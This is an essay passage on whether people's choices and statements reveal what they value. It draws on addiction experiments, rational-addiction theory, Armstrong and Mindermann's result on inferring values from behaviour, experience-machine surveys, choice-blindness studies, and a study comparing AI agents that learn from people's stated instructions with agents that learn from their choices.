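People who distrust their own future choices sometimes try to prevent them. These attempts are also choices, so anyone who treats choices as evidence of what people value has to count them.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman report offering smokers in the Philippines a savings account to help them quit. Those who accepted deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the account accepted it, although someone who was content to smoke would have had no reason to.

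The researchers randomly chose which smokers received the offer. Those who received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and surprise tests at 12 months showed that the effect had lasted. If the offer helped only the smokers who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

Most smokers turned the account down, and Americans were similarly reluctant in a trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015). Ninety per cent of smokers assigned to a programme that paid them to quit accepted it, but only 13.7 per cent accepted one that required them to deposit their own money. Six months later, 15.7 per cent of those assigned to the payment programme and 10.2 per cent of those assigned to the deposit programme had stopped smoking, compared with 6 per cent of smokers who received the usual help. Some of those who refused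 the deposit may have been happy to smoke. Others may have thought they could quit without it, or expected to fail and lose the money.

A smoker who pays to restrict their future choices may still value only pleasure. Suppose Anna, the pure hedonist from the earlier example, smokes. A cigarette gives her 10 units of pleasure at once but reduces her later pleasure by 15 units, and she gives only half weight to anything that isn't immediate.

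| When Anna decides | Pleasure | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 | −2.5 |
| With the cigarette in her hand | 10 | 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 | +2.5 |

The day before, Anna would pay to make the cigarette unavailable, but once she is holding it, she smokes it. Her choices conflict even though she cares only about pleasure on both days. So attempts at self-restraint are good evidence that people sometimes act against their own plans, but they are not evidence against hedonism.

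In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for the same conflict in phone use. They studied about 2,000 American adults and gave a random group an app that let them limit their future use of social media, browsers and YouTube. Nobody paid them to set limits, but over 12 weeks they spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the others, or 16 per cent less. The researchers paid another group to cut down for three weeks. That group's use fell by 56 minutes a day during that time and was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

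Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, but that figure, unlike the 22-minute fall in use, depends on their model of how people choose. The fall is fairly modest, and most of the limit group's time on these apps was evidently still spent by choice.

Experiments with Facebook let us compare what people choose with how they feel afterwards. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to do this. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and slightly raised a combined measure of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, these users chose to spend over a fifth less time on Facebook than the others. A much larger study before the 2020 election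 found smaller improvements in mood, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

Many users therefore wanted a substantial payment to give up Facebook, even though leaving it made them a little happier on average. They may have misjudged how they would feel, wanted Facebook more than they liked it, or dreaded being left out while others stayed. But the group that deactivated also knew less about the news at the end. Some users may have been willing to give up a little happiness to stay informed, which would reflect what they valued rather than a mistake.

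Drugs that reduce craving can change how much people want something without changing its price or what they know about it. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, may do this. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, none of whom was seeking treatment, weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Semaglutide moderately reduced how much they drank in a laboratory session (a standardised effect of 0.48) and their weekly craving (0.39). It also reduced how many drinks they had on days when they drank, but not the number of days on which they drank.

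The evidence is still mixed. In a 2022 trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, in 127 patients, Mette Klausen and colleagues found no overall reduction in heavy drinking days compared with placebo. It is also unclear whether these drugs act only on wanting. *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction*, a review that relies mostly on animal studies, reports that they reduce both the effort animals make to get a drug and the time animals choose to spend where they once received it. The review interprets the second effect as a sign of reduced liking. If a patient drinks less because wine no longer tastes as good, the injection has made wine a worse option rather than corrected a mistake.

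### Addicts who plan ahead

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy denied that addiction has to involve a mistake. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they model addicts as people with stable preferences who take the future into account. Past consumption builds up a stock. A larger stock makes life worse, for example through illness and tolerance, but makes the next dose more worthwhile.

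Suppose a day without cigarettes is worth 10 to someone who has never smoked, and a day with them is worth 12. After years of smoking, a day without cigarettes is worth 3 and a day with them is worth 8. Smoking has made every day worse, but the smoker now gains 5 from smoking instead of 2. To quit, they would have to live through days worth 3 until the effects of past smoking wore off. A smoker who cares little about the distant future may decide not to quit. They can sincerely wish they were a non-smoker and still prefer the next cigarette to going without.

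If addicts plan ahead, they should cut down as soon as they expect prices to rise. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by about 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent in the long run, as people's stocks of past consumption decline.

The test was too easy to pass. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same method to Canadian data and found that milk was more addictive than cigarettes. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) ran a better test, using tax rises that legislatures had announced but not yet introduced, and found that smokers did cut down in advance. But they pointed out that a person who looks ahead and lacks self-control would also cut down in advance.

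Addicts who respond to prices may still be compelled in some sense. Robinson and Berridge compare addiction to prolonged starvation. A starving person may resist food several times, or wait if threatened, but is unlikely to resist every time. On this view, a craving works by distorting choices, so we should expect addicts to respond to rewards and punishments.

Unlike a tempted addict, Becker and Murphy's rational addict has no reason to pay for fewer options, since they can simply decline a cigarette they don't want. The smokers who opened savings accounts in the Philippines don't fit this description. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) also found that people who were likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes rose. Higher prices should make a rational addict worse off, but a tempted addict may welcome the help resisting cigarettes.

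However, nearly nine in ten of the Filipino smokers declined the account, and most people who become dependent on a drug eventually stop. Some of these people may be close to the rational addicts Becker and Murphy describe. But even a perfectly rational addict wouldn't prove the proponent right, because consistent choices don't show what someone cares about.

### Three accounts of one smoker

The dispute over rational addiction is hard to settle because an observer has to use the same choices to work out both what a person values and how well they act on it. At least three accounts fit the behavior of someone who declines cigarettes on calm mornings but smokes in bars.

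| Account | What the smoker values | How the smoker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Smoking in bars, but not in the morning | Always picks the best option |
| Perverse | Smoking in the morning, but not in bars | Always picks the worst option |
| Tempted | Not smoking at all | Picks the best option except when a craving takes over |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither more evidence nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to pick out the right account. They proved their results for machines that try to infer human values from behavior, but the reasoning also applies to human observers.

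In their notation, R is what a person values, expressed as a number for each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns these values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The behaviour is π, so an account of a person fits when p(R) = π. They assume that the machine already has data on what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

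The first step is to show that any set of values can fit the smoker's behaviour, if it is paired with a planner that ignores those values and always produces that behaviour. Such an account is implausible, but the behaviour alone can't rule it out. If a machine has no other information, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, there are possible values for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

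In the second step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes p and R can produce the behaviour if we add one short instruction to apply p to R. The program for an account therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

The third step is to find accounts almost as short as that. In one, the person values nothing and just follows the pattern of behaviour. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always picks the option they value most. In the last, the person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the option they value least. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few short instructions, so all three are among the simplest accounts. The competent and perverse smokers in the table are examples.

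The fourth step is to take any account that fits, swap everything the person likes with everything they dislike, and have the planner treat likes as dislikes. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. In the reversed account of the tempted smoker, for example, the smoker would love to smoke all day, but perversely declines cigarettes on calm mornings and does what they want only when a craving takes over.

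Suppose, using made-up numbers, that describing the smoker's behaviour takes 1,000 symbols and each extra instruction takes 10. The silly accounts take about 1,020. A sensible account also has to specify which choices were lapses and how strong each bias is, so it might take 1,200, and its opposite would take about 1,210. Someone who preferred the simplest account would choose a silly one, and would have almost no reason to prefer the sensible account to its opposite.

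Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are longer. They point out that such an account would need a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and the same person can change their mind. The proof depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible account could have a one-symbol name, though nobody would consider that language a fair measure of simplicity.

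The theorem affects the earlier test involving Anna and Ben. Ben's refusal of a harmless drug showed that he wasn't a hedonist only because the example assumed that he chose well. A determined hedonist could say that Ben values only pleasure and always refuses the drug by mistake. Further offers wouldn't refute this, because the hedonist could call each new refusal another mistake.

Scientific theories that make all the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, makes this point about two versions of general relativity and then turns to preferences, where the choice between accounts does matter. The competent smoker and the tempted smoker buy the same cigarettes, but a friend who wants to help should leave the first alone and hide the second one's lighter.

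Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, use a simulation of 150 people watching recommended videos to show how far choices can differ from values. When a program that knew everything about the users picked the video they were most likely to finish, they finished it about 77 per cent of the time. When a program picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished it about 46 per cent of the time. On a scale where doing something else instead was worth 0, the second program's videos were worth about +3 to the users, and the first program's about −2.4. Gorman and Armstrong could measure this only because they had decided in advance which features of a video satisfied the users' preferences and which were tricks, such as cliffhangers.

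People constantly make such judgements in everyday life, and often agree. If someone is red in the face and shouting insults, we assume they are angry and not enjoying themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call these shared beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be enough to infer what people value. The theorem is therefore compatible with knowing something about what smokers value, but it implies that anyone who claims to have learned this from choices has also assumed something about which choices are mistakes.

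### Deciding which choices to ignore

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to make such assumptions explicit. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), they argue that a cue, such as the smell of smoke, can put an addict into a "hot" state in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) turns this into a general method, in which the economist first discards choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or processed information badly. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

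Suppose the smoker declines a cigarette on five calm mornings and accepts one on five evenings in a bar. If the economist keeps all ten choices, neither option counts as better. If the economist discards the evenings because the bar set off a craving, not smoking counts as better. If the economist instead discards the mornings, perhaps because the smoker had just read a leaflet that exaggerated the risks, smoking counts as better.

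The method therefore depends on good reasons to discard a choice, which Bernheim and Rangel look for in psychology and neuroscience. Evidence like Robinson and Berridge's could show that on those evenings the smoker wanted cigarettes more than they liked them.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that this kind of approach relies on judgements about human flourishing that choices can't supply. A brain scan might show that someone wants a cigarette more than they will like it. Calling this an error assumes that liking matters more than wanting, and not everyone agrees. One reader of Alexander's essay, who knew the research on happiness, would rather have what they wanted than what would make them happy. Another, who had reorganised their life around the same research, was astonished by the first.

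The objection is especially serious in a dispute about hedonism. A hedonist could discard the choices of the Carnegie medallists because they acted without thinking, and a critic could discard the choices of heroin users because the drug has changed them. Each would then find that the remaining choices supported their view.

Some errors are much less controversial. Sam, who ate the wasabi, was wrong about what was on her spoon, and we can say so without deciding what she ought to value. The cocaine users who thought both buttons gave them nothing were also wrong about their options. People with different views about pleasure could agree to discard these choices. But a smoker in a bar may know exactly what a cigarette contains, how it will feel and what it will do to their lungs, in which case no false belief explains the choice.

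The woman with the electrode presumably also knew what the stimulator did to her. Anyone who honoured her request for limits but ignored her later demand for the device had to decide that the request expressed what she valued and the demand expressed a craving. That is probably right, given how she was living, but no one could have told it from the request and the demand alone.

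## Are statements about wireheading better evidence than choices?

Nobody has ever had the option of perfect wireheading, so choices can't show directly whether people would take it. The most direct evidence is what people say when a philosopher or pollster describes such an option. The proponent on LessWrong distrusted these answers and preferred to rely on choices, but choices about heroin, games and electrodes are also hard to interpret.

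### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember entering, so everything will seem real. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In the later version, Nozick asks whether you would enter for the rest of your life.

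Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into the machine. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his 1974 book, he explains that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people's preference for reality doesn't prove that reality is good for them. The argument against psychological hedonism avoids this problem because that theory is about what people seek. One sincere refusal by someone who understood the offer would be a counterexample, as a rescuer's sacrifice might be. However, it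 is hard to tell whether anyone's answer meets those conditions.

### People who are already inside

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether they would leave a simulated life, rather than whether they would enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each version of the story to about 24 students.

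| What De Brigard told people about life outside | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| They are in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% |

If people cared above all about living in reality, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation, adds risk aversion, and points to users of the online world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences. But people in Second Life are talking to other people and can log off.

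The groups were small, so one student's answer changed a result by about four percentage points. We also learn little from the prison version, because someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to spend their life in a cell. Comparing the 13 per cent who chose prison with the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's machine is misleading, because most of Weijers's students weren't facing anything nearly as bad as prison.

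Basil Smith (2011) asked a similar question of a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent said they would stay in the machine. He also noted that people who leave the machine lose every relationship they have. Wanting to stay with the people one knows may be a preference for the status quo, but it isn't obviously irrational.

### What a reversal can show

A made-up example shows why De Brigard's results don't refute Nozick. Emma cares only about pleasure, but she dreads change, and leaving her present life would reduce her pleasure by 30 units. Frank dreads change just as much, but he also values living in reality at 20 units.

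| Offer | Emma | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| She or he is in reality, and the machine is 10 units more pleasant | Stays in reality (10 − 30 = −20) | Stays in reality (10 − 20 − 30 = −40) |
| She or he is in the machine, which is 10 units more pleasant than reality | Stays in the machine (−10 − 30 = −40) | Stays in the machine (−10 + 20 − 30 = −20) |
| She or he is in reality, and the machine is 45 units more pleasant | Enters (45 − 30 = 15) | Stays in reality (45 − 20 − 30 = −5) |
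| Both must start a new life, equally pleasant in the machine or in reality | Doesn't mind which | Chooses reality (by 20) |

With a machine that is 10 units better, both of them stay where they are. A survey that found this pattern would show that they dislike change, but not whether they also care about reality. The last two offers do distinguish between them.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) tested something close to the last offer. He told 81 people recruited online about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris must now start a new life in one or the other, and will be equally happy in either. Seventy-three of the 81 said that reality would be better for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

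The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a severe flaw. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers. If all 81 had picked at random, the chance of 73 or more choosing reality would be less than one in a trillion. When he asked people to explain their answers, only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

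That reply seems right, but the 90 per cent result shows only that most people gave reality some weight, not how much. When two options are equally pleasant, even a very slight preference for reality decides the choice. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suggest that, in comparisons like this one, people may prefer the real life because it does some good in the world, even when the question is only about what is best for the person living it. That would be a problem for Rowland's argument about well-being, but it wouldn't help a psychological hedonist, who has to deny that people care about doing good except as a means to pleasure.

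### Wording, disbelief and absent friends

Weijers had invented Boris for a different test, in which life in the machine was far more enjoyable than life in reality. About 55 per cent of his students said that Boris should choose the machine, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), the slides for a later talk, attributes this difference of about 40 points to three successive changes. Rewording the scenario to remove distractions accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12.

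Only the last step deals purely with the status quo. Asking about a stranger was also meant to reduce attachment to the present, but it changes the question from what people would choose to what they think is best for someone else. People can sincerely recommend dentistry to a stranger without wanting to be dentists, so their answers about what is best for Boris are weak evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

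Some people also refuse because they don't believe the description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Another 10 per cent seemed to imagine something more sinister than Nozick described, and 9 per cent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, as the 1974 version required. Excluding these answers leaves about 31 refusals and 13 acceptances, so roughly 70 per cent still refuse. This calculation favours the hedonist, because it keeps every acceptance even though some of those who accepted may have misunderstood the offer too.

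Training in philosophy doesn't help people much in imagining the scenario as described. Guido Löhr (2018) found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had failed to do so, compared with 39 per cent of other people. Some of the philosophers said they couldn't leave their children or that a girlfriend would be sad, although the instructions told them to ignore such things. These reasons are mistakes as answers to Nozick's question, but they are quite informative about what the philosophers cared about.

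Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people accepted a machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Pills are more familiar than tanks with electrodes, which probably explains part of the increase. But the pill also leaves people in the real world, among the people they know, and changes only how they feel. This should make no difference to a pure hedonist if the pleasure is the same. Somebody like Ben, who refused the harmless drug because it would cost him his family and work, has a good reason to accept the pill and refuse the machine. The increase may therefore partly reflect a preference that hedonism rules out, as well as confusion about machines.

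Weijers's 2018 talk contains the most direct evidence that other people matter. He told 140 American adults that a machine would give them vastly more enjoyable lives, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again. Inside the machine, these participants would meet only simulations of the people they had lost. In this group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

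A hedonist can explain the increase by saying that reality without friends is lonely. The rival explanation is that many people had been staying for their friends and no longer had a reason to. Both may be true, and the question didn't separate them. The slides describe work that had not been peer reviewed. The 42 per cent is also far above the 16 per cent in the earlier survey, although Weijers regarded the new scenario as basically a clean version of Nozick's. The sample and much of the wording had changed. No single percentage from these surveys is a reliable estimate of the share of humanity that would wirehead.

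### Do people know why they refuse?

The proponent dismissed people's reasons for refusing as confabulation. The reversals do show that people's answers depend on things they don't mention. A student who says "I want a real life" may have been swayed by a dislike of change. But a person can have several motives at once, and finding one that the student left out doesn't show that they made up the one they gave.

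One reader of the 2011 post objected that people's beliefs about their desires are surely correlated with their desires, so a sincere refusal must be at least some evidence that the person doesn't want to wirehead. The reader asked whether the proponent really thought people were no more likely to be right than wrong about this.

Refusing the machine is weak evidence that a person is not a hedonist. Suppose the machine is offered to 100 hedonists and 100 people who also care about things other than pleasure. Ninety of the second group refuse, and so do 60 of the hedonists, out of fear or habit. Of the 150 people who refuse, 90, or 60 per cent, are not hedonists, compared with 50 per cent of everyone. Refusal would be worthless as evidence only if both groups refused equally often. However, whatever misleads one hedonist probably misleads many others, so a thousand refusals are not a thousand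 independent pieces of evidence.

The proponent called the disagreement a major reason for not endorsing wireheading. But the proponent expected minds shaped by reward to wirehead whenever they can, and so thought the refusals needed explaining. Mistaken introspection could explain them without a new assumption, because psychologists already know that it happens. This argument assumes that a mind shaped by reward must be seeking reward, which is no safer an assumption here than it was for rescuers who learned to help because of praise.

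The best evidence that people misreport their own reasons comes from experiments on **choice blindness**. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter when later suspicions were included. When they didn't notice, most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised a feature, such as earrings, that was missing from the face they had chosen.

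The effect extends beyond strangers' faces to tastes and moral opinions. In a supermarket, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) secretly swapped samples of jam after shoppers had picked a favourite. No more than half noticed, even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple for bitter grapefruit. In 2012, the same group used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions, and 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed statements. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

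These results are a good reason to doubt people's explanations for refusing the machine, which Weijers also admits might not be their real reasons. They are a weaker reason to doubt the refusals themselves. The participants who explained the wrong photograph were mistaken about what they had chosen and why, but they had still picked a face, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they hadn't preferred it.

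The experiments also give reason to doubt choices as evidence. In later work by the same group, people who had been tricked into believing they chose a face they had actually rejected often chose that face when they saw the pair again. An observer who recorded only the second choice would have mistaken the effect of the trick for the person's original preference.

People sometimes do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe carefully how they had chosen. After these interviews, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Introspection may therefore be a skill that people usually use badly. If so, a considered refusal of the machine would be better evidence than a box ticked at the start of a lecture.

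### Can someone be mistaken about not wanting to wirehead?

In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala argues that people can be wrong about whether they will like something, but not about whether they want it. If someone comes to want a thing after trying it, the experience has changed them, and they weren't wrong before. One reader was amazed that so few people objected to the claim that nobody can be wrong about what they want, since the site is devoted to correcting errors.

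Another reader offered sushi as a counterexample. He doesn't want to try it, but a friend persuades him, and he then eats it all the time. It seems natural to say he was mistaken. But if somebody forces a committed vegetarian to eat beef, and she likes it so much that she can't stop, it seems wrong to say she was mistaken to refuse, because she had never objected to the taste.

A third reader attributed the difference to what each person expects. The man who avoids sushi wrongly predicts that it will taste bad. Someone who refuses to wirehead may correctly predict that it will feel wonderful and refuse anyway. This explanation fits many refusals, but not all. Some of Weijers's students expected the machine to malfunction, and a better description of it might have changed their minds, just as a reliable adviser's tip should change Wei Dai's mind about the ice cream.

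Wei Dai tried to define more generally which changes of mind count as corrections. He accepted those that come from new evidence, thinking something through, or fixing an error in reasoning. He rejected those that come from brain damage or new errors, and was undecided about deliberate changes to the brain. He counted learning what wireheading feels like as new evidence.

Sotala doubted that anyone could learn how good wireheading feels without being changed in other ways. A description tells people that wireheading would be the best feeling possible, which they already knew. A memory of the feeling isn't the same as the feeling, and it might leave a person with a longing for more, sadness, or nothing much, depending on what else they associate with it. Wei Dai answered that people can know something is the best without knowing how good it is.

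The claim in Sotala's title seems too strong. People can refuse to wirehead because of a false belief about the device, and they can be wrong about whether that is why they refuse. But showing that some refusals are mistaken doesn't show that all are.

### What people say and what they later do

Even a sincere and well-informed answer may be a poor prediction of what someone would do. Economists call the gap between what people say they would do and what they do **hypothetical bias**. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. In the median comparison, the hypothetical payment was 1.35 times the real one. The average ratio was about 2.6 because a few studies found much larger gaps.

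For a typical purchase, then, what people say is inflated but still useful. Statements about one-off dilemmas may be less reliable. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to shock one other mouse instead. Of those who believed the situation was real, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of those who only imagined it. (No mouse received a shock.) Participants' answers to standard questions about runaway trolleys didn't predict who would press.

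The experience machine is much more like the case of the mice than like a purchase. People have no practice with such offers, and a wrong answer has no consequences for them. Their answers could also be wrong in either direction. Refusing a hypothetical machine is easy and sounds serious, so more people might accept a real one than say they would. The same may be true of the polls on legal heroin. But some people who tick "accept" on a form might refuse a real machine. Researchers can correct answers about purchases by observing what people buy, but they have no real choices to compare with answers about the machine.

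Smith raised a similar objection to all surveys about the machine, arguing that people filling in a form are not in the same state of mind as someone facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm answer may be better, since the surveys are meant to help us reason about what is valuable, not to predict behaviour. This is a fair defence of the surveys as philosophy, but Smith's objection still applies to the proponent's claim, which was about what people would choose.

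### Teaching an AI agent what one wants

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared statements and choices directly. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. People could earn money from the agents' decisions, so they had reason to write clearly. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, another received only the written instructions, and each predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

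| Information the agent received | Share of later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the choices | 73% |

Choices were a better guide than written instructions, and two well-chosen choices were enough to match the instructions. The proponent could reasonably cite this. But the instructions were still better than no information, which supports the reader who said that people's statements must be some evidence of what they want. Choices were the better guide for 46 per cent of people, instructions were better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor judges of which would represent them better. When one agent did better, 56 per cent of people picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

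Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Instructions that an AI wrote from people's choices did almost as well as the choices themselves, so the right words can convey the information. People whose choices broke the standard rules for weighing risks benefited most from making choices instead of writing instructions, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe in a few sentences. People asked about the experience machine don't have this problem, since they only have to say yes or no.

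There are two other reasons not to extend the result to wireheading. First, the agents had seen choices between lotteries and had to predict choices between very similar lotteries. Nobody has a record of 13 earlier decisions about perfect pleasure, so a prediction would have to rely on much less similar choices, such as using heroin or playing FarmVille. Second, Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well they predicted the person's later choices. That is sensible for small gambles, but it assumes that the choices are right. An agent that learned from a smoker's purchases would predict further purchases very well, so it would score higher than an agent that learned from the smoker's note saying they wanted to quit. Ellis and Huang point out that it may be unclear what a person truly prefers when temptation or a wish to look good makes their words differ from their choices.

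### Letting words and choices check each other

When people's statements and choices conflict, it helps to find out whether either changes as they learn more. A researcher could ask everyone who refused the machine for fear of a breakdown to read the description again, quiz them on it, and repeat the question. If most of them then accepted, they had first refused because they expected the machine to fail. Those who still refused would have given much better evidence that they cared about something besides pleasure.

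Repeating a choice can reveal errors too. *Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment in which researchers set the value of several imaginary goods for each participant, who started with only rough guesses of those values. Participants learned most of the values by trying the goods, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. So a settled habit is usually better evidence than a first try. But participants tried fewer new goods over time and never learned some of the values, so a person can also settle into a stable pattern of choices without discovering something they would have liked.

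Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of a choice can reveal mistakes that their repeated choices don't, including habits they regret. It can also help when choosing is itself unpleasant. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that choices are misleading when the act of choosing brings guilt, pride or anxiety, and they combine choices with people's reports of how they feel. For example, a person might decline a wirehead device only because saying yes in front of their family would be mortifying, yet be happy to find that someone had already installed it.

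Researchers paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, and those users went through something like this. Their reports agreed with their later choices, so many of them had probably been using Facebook more than they really wanted.

None of this works well for an option that alters the person judging it. People can't be fully informed about perfect bliss without feeling it, and feeling it might change what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a similar point in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires say they are delighted, but you can't tell whether they discovered something good or just acquired a vampire's tastes. Repeated choice has the same weakness, because the first experience has already changed the person who chooses again. And if later endorsement counted as evidence, it would also count in favour of the condition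 of Sotala's anti-wirehead, who is in agony and wants it to continue.

Volunteers could use the device for a day and choose again once its effects had worn off, as in the fairer test of heroin. This might avoid some of these problems, but acceptances would still be hard to interpret if the device had left a craving. Without a craving, volunteers would be judging from a faded memory, as Sotala expected. Refusals would be easier to interpret, at least from people who remembered the day as the most pleasant of their lives and didn't expect the device to make them miserable later. They couldn't be refusing out of ignorance, and any craving would have pushed them to accept.
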